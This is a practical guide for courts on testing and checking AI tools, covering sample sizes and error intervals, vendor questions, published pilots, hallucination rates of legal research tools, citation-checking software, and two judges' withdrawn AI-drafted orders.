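A court can test a tool without knowing how it works. The court gives the tool filings for which staff already know the right answers, such as which queue a motion belongs in, and counts how often the tool's answers differ. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts accepts an independent evaluation as a substitute for understanding the tool.

Testing a tool supports predictions only about filings like those in the sample, whereas someone who can read a rule-based program can predict what it will do with a filing it has never processed. Williams notes that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record. A sample of 300 filings may also contain no example of something that occurs in one filing in a thousand. The results apply to the version tested, which the vendor may replace next month.

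Williams adds that anyone who sees only a tool's outputs will miss some errors, so the error rate they measure is a lower bound. This is true if checkers overlook errors, as they easily do with omissions. But when the right answer is obvious, such as which queue a motion belongs in, a random sample can overstate or understate the error rate.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Before collecting filings, the court has to decide what the tool is for and which errors matter. The Council of Europe, in its work on summarising judicial decisions, points out that what a summary should preserve depends on who will read it and how they will use it. A clerk can safely docket a case from a summary that omits Exhibit K, but the same omission would do harm in a summary for the judge.

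People who don't first agree on what counts as an error will count different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts. One marked 176 and the other 154, mostly in different places. Their overlap score was about 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0.20 when a match also required the same type of error.

A project in Los Angeles shows how to test a tool more carefully. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks requests for default judgment, a ruling for the claimant when the defendant doesn't respond. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases and spend about four minutes on each. The tool isn't administrative, because it informs decisions, but much of the work is clerical: finding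 a date or an amount in about 55 pages and comparing it with another.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to divide the review into seven requirements, such as sworn evidence supporting the debtor's address, and then split these into yes-or-no questions. They also sorted defects by their consequences. Some defects, such as a claim filed too late, should prevent the judgment. Others should reduce the amount, and the rest only require the claimant to amend the complaint. A clerk's office could grade errors in summaries similarly, treating a wrong payment date as material and a misspelt street name as minor.

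### What to ask the vendor

The vendor may already know about failures that the court would take months to discover. Before testing anything, the court should ask:

- Which documents did you test the product on, how many were there, and who decided what was correct?
- Which kinds of document does it handle badly?
- Does each statement in the output link to the page that supports it?
- Does the product log the input, the output and the model version?
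- How much notice will we get before the model changes, and can we keep the old version while we retest?
- Who is responsible if the product makes a mistake?

Testing a tool on few documents gives an imprecise estimate of its error rate. A vendor whose tool got 49 of 50 documents right can advertise 98% accuracy, but the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10.5%. If the tool got 4,900 of 5,000 right, the plausible range is 1.6% to 2.4%. Neither range is a good guide to the error rate on the court's own filings if the vendor tested short, typed contracts.

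The consortium suggests that vendors and users agree on safeguards such as links to sources and built-in instructions like "don't make up case law". The links are more useful because staff can check citations against the sources. An instruction may make fabrication less common, but it doesn't guarantee that a citation is real.

The question about responsibility comes from Aaron Judy, head of innovation for Maricopa County in Arizona. Runyon quotes him in *New guide* on the legal and reputational risk of leaving it unanswered. Judy also warns that courts sometimes budget only for the purchase price and ignore updates, retraining and legal compliance. The budget should also cover retesting.

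### Building the test set

The court should draw its test set at random from its own recent records, because a vendor's demonstration files are probably cleaner. If scanned, very long or non-English filings are rare, the court can add more of them, but it should report their results separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

Someone then has to write the answer key, and the consortium wants several legal professionals who know the subject and the jurisdiction to vet it. In Los Angeles, three law students independently reviewed each of 188 cases, and the majority decided whether each requirement was met. The reviews took an average of 14.1 minutes each, or about 130 hours in total. Before the vote, reviewers agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. High agreement can be partly due to chance, because two people who mark nearly every case "satisfied" will usually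 agree. After a standard correction for chance, the 92% agreement on one requirement was only moderate.

The researchers used 20 cases to develop the tool and kept the other 168 for the test. A court that adjusts its prompts should likewise set aside separate filings for testing, since prompts tuned on the test filings will look better than they are. It should also withhold the test answers from the vendor. The consortium recommends changing standard test inputs over time so that vendors can't program their products for those specific inputs.

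When staff test a tool's summaries, a list of points that each summary must contain is a better answer key than a colleague's version, which may be unreliable. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored human-written summaries lower than those from any of the AI models. One complaint was that a human-written summary was "too brief and missing essential evidence". The writers may have made less effort because they knew it was an exercise, although two other people had checked their work.

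Random samples also contain few examples of rare defects. For two of the seven Los Angeles requirements, no case in the experiment was defective. The tool was right 96% and 98% of the time on these, but a program that approved every case would have scored 100%. A court can test whether a tool catches a rare defect by adding files that have it to the sample. The results for those files measure how often the tool catches the defect, but not how common it is.

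### Running the old process beside the tool

A court that expects perfection from a tool may reject one that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. A court in Los Angeles had granted default judgment in all 188 cases that Worledge and colleagues reviewed. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a judgment for less money, and 32% needed an amendment first.

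To compare review with and without the tool, a court can put the same filings through both processes, using different people for each so that nobody sees the tool's answer before giving their own. It should time all the work, including checking the tool's output. In the Los Angeles experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then had up to ten minutes to review each case. Half of the reviews used the tool. With it, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter.

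The average combines very different results for different tasks. Students with the tool caught 94% of the requests for more than was claimed in the complaint, compared with 61% without it. For unsupported addresses, the figures were 63% with the tool and 68% without it, a difference of only one case. The students were new to the work, had a checklist, and had more time than court staff. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself.

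### Setting a limit and reading the result

The court should set a limit on errors before it sees the test results, while nobody has a reason to defend the product. The consortium recommends specific thresholds for hallucinations, and Williams argues that thresholds should differ by task.

Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings a year, and its clerks put about 3% of them in the wrong queue. The court decides to let a tool do the sorting only if a test shows an error rate below 3%. In the test, the tool sorts 300 randomly chosen filings and gets six wrong, an observed error rate of 2%.

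Another 300 filings might have produced three errors or ten, so the court needs a range as well as the 2%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The familiar formula gives 2% plus or minus 1.6 points, but it works badly when errors are rare. With no errors at all, its range has no width, as if the tool could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n items, with z = 1.96, its ends are:

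(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 300, this gives about 0.9% to 4.3%.

| Illustrative result | Plausible true error rate | Errors in 10,000 filings | Below the 3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors in 300 | 0.9% to 4.3% | About 90 to 430 | Not established |
| 24 errors in 1,200 | 1.3% to just under 3% | About 135 to 296 | Yes, barely |
| 0 errors in 300 | Up to about 1% | Up to about 100 | Yes |
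| 0 errors in 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% | Up to about 10 | Yes |

The tool made six errors in 300 filings, so the court can't yet hand the sorting over to it, although it may well be better than the clerks. The court can keep checking every filing while it tests the tool on more of them. The tool would have passed if the court had set the error limit at 5%.

If a tool makes no errors in a test of 300 filings, the court can't confidently claim an error rate much below 1%. A tool that got one filing in a hundred wrong would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. An error rate of 1% is very good for sorting filings, but with a redaction tool it could mean that 100 of every 10,000 published documents reveal something private. Even after a test of 3,000 documents with no errors, the number could still be ten, so a person has to check any document that could cause harm before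 the court publishes it.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If a clerk checks 300 dates from ten summaries, and one badly scanned filing causes 20 wrong dates, those errors share a single cause, so the sample is effectively ten filings rather than 300 independent dates.

The court should also check which types of filings the errors come from. Suppose five of the six errors came from the 60 scanned filings in the sample. The tool then got 8.3% of scanned filings wrong (3.6% to 18.1%) but 0.4% of the rest (0.1% to 2.3%). The court could use the tool for typed filings and leave scanned ones to clerks. Because the court noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, it should confirm the pattern with a new sample.

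### Why document review could be measured

Courts have accepted this kind of statistical evidence for more than a decade in technology-assisted review of documents for lawsuits. Suppose the software selects 500 documents out of 10,000, and lawyers find that 400 are relevant. Its precision, the share of its selections that are relevant, is 80%. The lawyers then read a random 475 of the 9,500 documents it left out and find five relevant ones, which suggests that about 100 of the 9,500 are relevant. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it selected, is therefore about 400 out of 500, or 80%. Because the sample contained only five relevant documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

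According to Williams, this works because the collection is fixed, a person can decide at reasonable cost whether a sampled document is relevant, and the standard is a rate, since nobody expects the software to find every relevant document. Some court tools share these features.

| Tool | Fixed set to check? | Cheap right answers? | Is a rate a good standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting filings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff can move misplaced filings in time |
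| Checking formal requirements | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not for filings rejected on their last day |
| Redacting names and addresses | Yes | Fairly, though someone must read every page | Not if one disclosure could endanger someone |
| Summarising and drafting | No | No | Not always |

As Williams says, each generated document is unique, so a judgment about one summary doesn't generalise. But a court can estimate how often the tool leaves something out by counting how many of 100 summaries omit a point on the court's list. A clerk would still have to check each summary she uses.

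The bigger obstacle is the time testing takes. At ten hours per 300-page filing, reading 300 of them would take one person about a year and a half. A court could test the tool on 30-page filings in a tenth of the time, but it would learn little about the long filings it most wants summarized.

### What pilots have published

Few public test results exist that a court could use in place of its own testing. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in British civil, family and administrative justice. Only seven had any public evaluation data, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Sargeant found that the existing evaluations were often internal, partial or thin, and that none examined whether human oversight of a deployed tool worked.

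#### Québec

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) is one of the more detailed reports by a court. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 22 volunteer judges had access to nine assistants for tasks such as rewriting, translation and finding articles of the Civil Code. The court blocked the assistants from summarising long texts, so the pilot provides little evidence about that use.

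The court tested each assistant with ten questions or texts. The five that retrieve legal texts quoted the expected passage word for word every time. But their answers were complete only 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the assistant, so testing accuracy alone would have missed many omissions. The citation assistant got nine references right and invented an author's first name in the tenth.

Ten questions are too few to establish a failure rate, because one failure in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The court also graded the answers internally, against what the question writers expected, and allowed a follow-up prompt if the first answer was incomplete.

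The report calls hallucinations marginal because the court documented fewer than ten across tests and 893 sessions of use. But the usage data do not measure the quality of individual exchanges, so judges may have missed others. The report suggests that they may have missed some from the citation assistant, which got a 90.9% satisfaction rate despite the invented name.

#### The Home Office

The clearest figures on summarising come from a government department rather than a court. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 trial that compared staff with and without AI summaries of asylum interviews. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. A check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

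Before anyone used the summaries, however, specialists reviewed all of them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The 23 minutes therefore apply only to summaries that passed this check, and the evaluation doesn't include how long the specialists took. An office that skipped the check would save the specialists' time but pass the bad summaries on to staff. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this was why they saved little time.

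#### Other pilots

The judiciary in England and Wales has piloted AI tools for summarising, redacting and building chronologies, but the Scottish Legal News report on the pilots gives no figures. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit lists faster production of summaries and case notes among the "pilot signals" from its transcription tool in tribunals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the tool makes mistakes.

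None of the published results from these pilots show how often a tool omits something material from a summary of a court filing. The Home Office's 9% is the closest figure, but it combines omissions with inaccuracies and comes from interview transcripts, which vary much less than the filings a court receives.

### Retesting after changes

Before judges started using the Québec court's assistants, Microsoft updated the underlying model from what the report calls GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. The assistants' behaviour changed enough that the team retested all of them, which delayed the launch by several weeks. The team later had to fix bugs by reconfiguring and retesting some of the assistants while judges were using them.

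The court now recommends tests after every platform update, a quick way for users to report problems, a procedure for suspending a faulty assistant, and named staff to do all this. It treats maintenance as a permanent cost. Siva Appavoo, who manages AI for New Jersey's courts and whom Runyon also quotes, similarly says the complexity comes after launch. He advises courts to watch for changes in the data and the court's own work, as well as in the model. For example, a new filing form could cause a sorting tool to make errors even if nobody has changed the tool.

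If the court keeps its test set, it can run the same filings through the old and new versions of the tool and compare the answers one by one. In the illustrative example, suppose the new version gets nine filings wrong that the old one got right, and corrects one of the old errors, so the total rises from six errors to 14. If the update had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one among the ten changed results would happen only about 2% of the time. Someone who compared only the confidence intervals for the two error rates, 0.9% to 4.3% and 2.8% to 7.7%, could miss the change because the intervals overlap.

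A language model's answers can vary even without an update, so the court should run the old version twice on the same filings and see how many results change. It should also add some new filings to each round of testing, because the old ones will gradually stop resembling those the court receives.

Tools sometimes change without notice, particularly public chatbots. A clerk could rerun the same 50 filings on the first Monday of each month and compare the results with the previous month's. This would probably reveal a large change, such as the tool suddenly getting one filing in ten wrong, but it could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%.

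## Checking summaries, research answers and drafts

Even a court that retests its tools every month has to check each summary, research answer and draft before using it. A clerk can check a research answer against the law reports and a summary against the document it condenses. A draft order needs both checks because it cites the law and describes the case.

### Checking a citation

A legal citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the case begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors from real court filings into five types: invented cases, case names that don't match the number, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and cases that don't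 support the claim. A clerk can check for all of these, and for cases that are no longer valid, in five steps.

1. Does the source exist? She looks it up in the law reports or a database of real judgments. If a free database doesn't have it, she tries another before concluding that someone invented it. CourtListener, a free American database, lacked about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.
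2. Do the name and number match? One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that number, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
3. Is the quotation exact? She searches the judgment for a few distinctive words and checks the page number. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* that the decision does not contain.
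4. Does the passage support the claim? She reads the passage and enough of the surrounding text to see who is speaking and what the court decided.
5. Is it still good law? She looks the case up in a citator, a service that lists later decisions and marks cases that another court has reversed or overruled. CourtListener doesn't provide this information.

If a citation fails a step, she can skip the rest and correct or remove the citation. The first two steps usually take a minute or two, while the fourth can take much longer because she has to read part of a judgment. The same steps work for a statute, except that in the last she checks whether the wording was in force on the relevant date.

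### Real cases that do not support the claim

Legal publishers' research tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that resemble the user's question, then gives them to the language model along with the question. The model is less likely to invent a case when it has real ones to cite, but it can still cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support.

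Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't support it. Their example is a statement that the American Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A lawyer would notice that error immediately, but many of the errors they found in commercial tools were far less obvious, and the statement itself was often wrong too.

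For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research produced an answer stating that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money, with a citation to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.* The case is real and discusses the phrase "any part of the property returned", so a clerk who stopped after the third step would have accepted the citation. But the Court held the opposite, because it read the phrase as referring to the property the banks lost, not the collateral.

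Many sentences in a judgment describe views other than the court's own, such as the parties' arguments and a lower court's reasoning. A search for similar wording can find these as easily as the court's ruling. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the judge described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property in an online game, and the Westlaw tool attributed that position to the court. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the tool presented a trial court's ruling as the view of the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed it. To catch such errors, the clerk has to check whose view the passage describes and then read how the case ended.

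Even an accurately described ruling may not apply to the case at hand. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the forum and the stage the case had reached. For instance, when an American court decides a motion to dismiss, it generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so its decision may describe how a company misled investors without establishing that it did.

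Overruled cases cause similar trouble. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* about searching cars as valid, and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong were the ones with no citation to check. A clerk should therefore find a source for every uncited statement of law, or delete the statement.

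### Error rates of research tools

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose questions that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points.

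Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters owns along with Westlaw, also hallucinated on about 17%, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

Some of the questions were difficult. About a third concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and another 11% contained a false premise. But the tools also made many errors on general research questions, some of which came from bar exam preparation. Westlaw's tool may have done worst partly because it wrote the longest answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that could be wrong and takes longer to check.

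These figures are more than two years old, and LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time the study came out. Williams points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether the tools have improved.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is the closest recent comparison. It examined eight researcher-built systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. Between about 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

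One of the best systems used GPT-5. On the data protection questions, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted on average, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim because each answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim independently has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 18 claims is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that nearly 99% of its tool's claims are right, even if a clerk finds errors in about one in five answers.

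The civil code results should be read with some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims, and for half of the systems it gives a higher rate than the broader measure, which should be impossible under their definitions. More importantly, the systems tested were not commercial products, so the results don't show whether Westlaw or Lexis has improved since 2024.

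General chatbots have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had a case name that didn't match the citation number. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are minimum error rates, since the researchers didn't check whether the real cases supported the text. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take more work to check.

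A chatbot's stated confidence does not reliably show which answers need checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law and counted the wrong answers they gave with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten. Meta AI gave 19, Perplexity nine and ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) four. Meta AI often applied rules from before the law changed, an error that a clerk would find only at the fifth step.

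*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. These problems are not limited to free chatbots. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

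### Software that checks citations

A court that receives hundreds of citations a day might want software to check them. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) calls manual verification of every AI-generated citation "unrealistic at scale" and recommends tools that flag likely errors. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in such tools, but courts do face this workload.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements that language models had made about cases. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were wrong. The researchers gave several models access to CourtListener and web search and tested them on 30% of this material.

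The system that found the most errors used GPT-5 with search tools. It found 84% of the errors, compared with 58% for GPT-5 without search tools, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

#### What this means for 100 citations

Suppose a clerk has a draft with 100 citations, and a quarter of them are wrong, as in the test. The GPT-5 system would find about 21 of the 25 errors, but it would flag about 52 citations in total because only 41% of its flags are right. The table also shows a draft with five errors, assuming that the software wrongly flags the same share of correct citations. All the numbers are rough because the researchers counted flagged pieces of text, and one citation can contain several.

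| Errors in 100 citations | Software | Citations flagged | Errors found | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | GPT-5 system | 52 | 21 | 31 | 4 |
| 25 | Claude Code | 21 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | GPT-5 system | 43 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Code | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

If a full check takes five minutes, checking all 100 citations takes more than eight hours. In the first draft, checking only the citations that the GPT-5 system flagged takes a little over four hours, but four of the 48 unflagged citations are wrong. With Claude Code, the clerk finishes in under two hours but misses nine errors. Saving time this way might be acceptable for an internal memo, but even one missed error could matter in an order that decides someone's rights.

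In the cleaner draft, the GPT-5 system raises about ten flags for each real error. A clerk who has just opened 20 flagged cases and found nothing wrong may start dismissing the flags without looking.

#### Which errors the software finds

The software was much better at some of the five steps than at others.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 system | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 94% |
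| Name and number don't match | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed content | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

The clerk could therefore let good software do the first two steps and spend her time on the others. She would still have to look into every citation it flags as invented, because a court that relied on the flag alone could easily be wrong in accusing a lawyer of inventing a case. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't have. The GPT-5 system flagged a quarter of these as errors, and a system using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

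An unflagged citation may also be one the software never checked. For each excerpt, the GPT-5 system could take at most 30 steps, such as running a search or opening a judgment. More than a third of the errors it missed were in citations it hadn't finished checking when it reached the limit. A court buying a citation checker should ask for a list that marks each citation as confirmed, doubtful or unchecked.

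The results might be worse in practice. Half of the excerpts contained at most two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. The invented citations they planted in the briefs also named law reports that don't exist, which may make them easier to spot than realistic fakes. On the other hand, the researchers blame many of the page-number failures on missing data, since only Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers for many cases, so a commercial checker with that data could do better.

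The software also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in common use. One brief quoted a court as saying "so theoretical and broad" when the judgment said "so abstract and sweeping". Running such a checker before a person reviews the draft therefore seems worthwhile, as long as nobody assumes that a draft with no flagged errors is correct.

### Checking a summary

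The clerk has to check a summary of a 300-page filing against the filing itself, because no law report exists for the facts in it. She first looks for errors in what the summary includes, then for anything it wrongly leaves out.

1. She divides the summary into separate statements. "The tenant stopped paying in March because the heating failed" contains three: that he stopped paying, that this was in March, and that the heating was the reason.
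2. She finds the page that supports each statement and writes the number beside it. If she can't find one, she deletes the statement.
3. She checks who is making each claim. If only the tenant says that the heating failed, the summary should say so.
4. She goes through the filing without looking at the summary and lists its headings, dates, parties and the relief each party wants. Then she looks for each item in the summary and decides whether any missing item matters.
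5. She looks at the page numbers from the second step for long gaps. If no statement comes from pages 140 to 210, she reads the beginning of each part of that stretch to see what the summary left out.

The fourth step works because people who write filings usually put their main points where a judge will see them. Suppose a claimant asks for $40,000 and, if the court refuses, for permission to amend her claim. If the summary mentions only the money, a clerk who has listed the relief requested will notice that the second request is missing. The clerk may still miss a point buried in a long paragraph, particularly if the filing is badly organised.

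Practice Source's *The Pragmatic Court, Part 2* is stricter and requires staff to still read the source document and treat the summary as a convenience. This is the safest approach, and it still lets the clerk use the summary as a guide before reading the document, but it gives up most of the time saved. Software could also help find omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries will contain errors and focuses on pointing out omissions and unsupported claims to the reviewer.

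#### When to read the whole document

For a short document, reading everything is quicker than checking the summary. Suppose a two-page summary contains 45 statements, and finding the support for each takes one minute if the tool gives page references and three minutes if it doesn't. Listing the headings, dates, parties and relief in the source would take 12 seconds per page, and reading it properly would take two minutes per page.

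| Length of source | Read it in full | Check the summary, with page references | Check the summary, without page references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 20 minutes | 47 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 25 pages | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 75 pages | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 300 pages | 10 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

On these assumptions, the clerk should read a document in full if it is shorter than about 25 pages, or 75 pages if the summary has no page references. A court can use its own times instead. Reading in full is also a better way to find omissions, so it is worth doing even when it takes somewhat longer.

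Some longer documents need a full reading too. If a judge will rely on the summary to decide a case, and nobody else will read the filing before the ruling, a missed argument may affect the result. A handwritten letter from someone without a lawyer may have no headings, and its most important sentence could be anywhere. In a long but well-organised filing, the clerk can read the disputed parts in full and check the rest through the summary.

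### Checking a draft order

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Both later explained what had happened in letters to the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts.

#### Judge Neals

The first order came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey. On 30 June 2025 his court issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. On 22 July a lawyer for the company wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that he wasn't asking the judge to reconsider the result.

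According to Senator Grassley's (2025) letter to the judge, the opinion contained serious errors. It attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It included quotations that did not appear in the earlier decisions it cited. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss some earlier cases that they had actually dismissed.

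Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the law school's rules and the judge's ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions, which he had communicated only verbally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but someone mistakenly docketed an early version before that review.

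Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyer's letter and issued a new one on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case. Grassley criticised the new opinion for not mentioning the withdrawn one. Neals replied that it did, and quoted the footnote. He has since put the ban in writing and "further" strengthened the review process, though his letter doesn't describe how.

#### Judge Wingate

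Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025 in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Here too, the usual process included several levels of review and a citation-checking tool, but someone docketed an early draft that had not been through these checks. The defendants pointed out the order's errors in a motion, and the court replaced it on 23 July.

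Wingate's letter doesn't list the errors in his order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the errors in both judges' orders together, including misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case. Those two errors were presumably in Wingate's order, since Grassley's letter to Neals mentions neither.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

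#### What the new rules would catch

Neals's ban could prevent all of these errors if everyone obeyed it, but the intern had already ignored the verbal version. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but it doesn't help anyone find an error after someone breaks it. The ban also leaves a gap, because Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools in which AI is unavoidable. A clerk may rely on an answer from such a tool that cites a real case for the opposite of what the case decided, as Westlaw's did with *Robers*.

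A second reader and printed cases can catch errors whatever their source, but each works only for some of them.

| Error | Second reader | Printed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation that isn't in the cited case | Yes, if she opens the case | Yes, if someone looks for the quotation |
| Wrong outcome of a cited case | Yes, if she reads how it ended | Yes, if someone reads the ending |
| Statement the defendants never made | Only if she opens the court record | No |
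| Misquoted state law | Only if she opens the statute | No |
| People who aren't in the case | Only if she checks the court record | No |
| Draft docketed before review | No | Only if someone checks for the printouts before docketing |

Printing the cases is a good rule because nobody can print an invented one, and the reviewer has the text at hand. But three of the errors in the table concern the facts of the case or a statute, and printed judgments would not reveal them. To catch them, the second clerk needs the complaint, the list of parties and the statute. She should trace every statement about the parties to a page in the record, as she would with a summary.

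Both judges mention that their citation-checking tool uses AI and that their law clerks verify its work. Liu and colleagues' results support this practice, because a checker is more likely to detect that a case doesn't exist than that the opinion misstates what a real case decided.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 case from Georgia, a lawyer for one side drafted an order that cited invented cases, and the judge adopted it without checking, Thomson Reuters reports. A ban on AI in the judge's office would not have prevented this. Courts often ask the winning lawyer for a draft order, and staff may not know how that lawyer wrote it. They should check its citations and facts as they would check those in a draft from their own office.

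In both the Neals and Wingate cases, the review process might have caught the errors, but the drafts never went through it. Adding another reviewer doesn't stop drafts from skipping review. A court could instead make it impossible to docket an order until a named person has confirmed that the review is complete. At a minimum, staff could mark every page of an unreviewed draft "DRAFT" and keep it in a separate folder, and the person who dockets orders could refuse any that still had the mark.

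## Checking transcripts, translations, filing checks and redactions

A clerk can compare a transcript, translation, filing check or redaction with its original, such as a recording, a text in another language, a brief or an unredacted document, even if nobody knows how the tool works. The comparison is quick for a typed filing, slow for a recording and impossible for a clerk who can't read the language of the original. A transcript also leaves much less room for choice than a summary, because it should contain only the words that people said, while two good summaries of the same filing can differ considerably.

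### Transcripts

The usual measure of a transcription tool is its word error rate. Someone types an exact transcript of a recording, and a program counts the words that the tool replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the exact transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

This formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a witness testifies, in 20 words, "I did not see Mr Hale sign, and he only paid me fifteen thousand dollars on the third of June".

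| What the tool gets wrong | Word error rate | Effect on the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Drops "and" and "the" | 10% | None |
| Drops "not" | 5% | The witness now saw him sign |
| Writes "fifty" for "fifteen" | 5% | The payment grows by $35,000 |
| Writes "Hall" for "Hale" | 5% | The testimony is about someone else |

A court that chose a tool by its word error rate would prefer any of the last three transcripts to the first. In an hour-long hearing of 9,000 words, a rate of 3% means 270 errors. Nearly all of them may be missing "ums" and "ands", but a few could change the meaning of the testimony. A court testing a tool should therefore count errors in names, numbers and negations separately.

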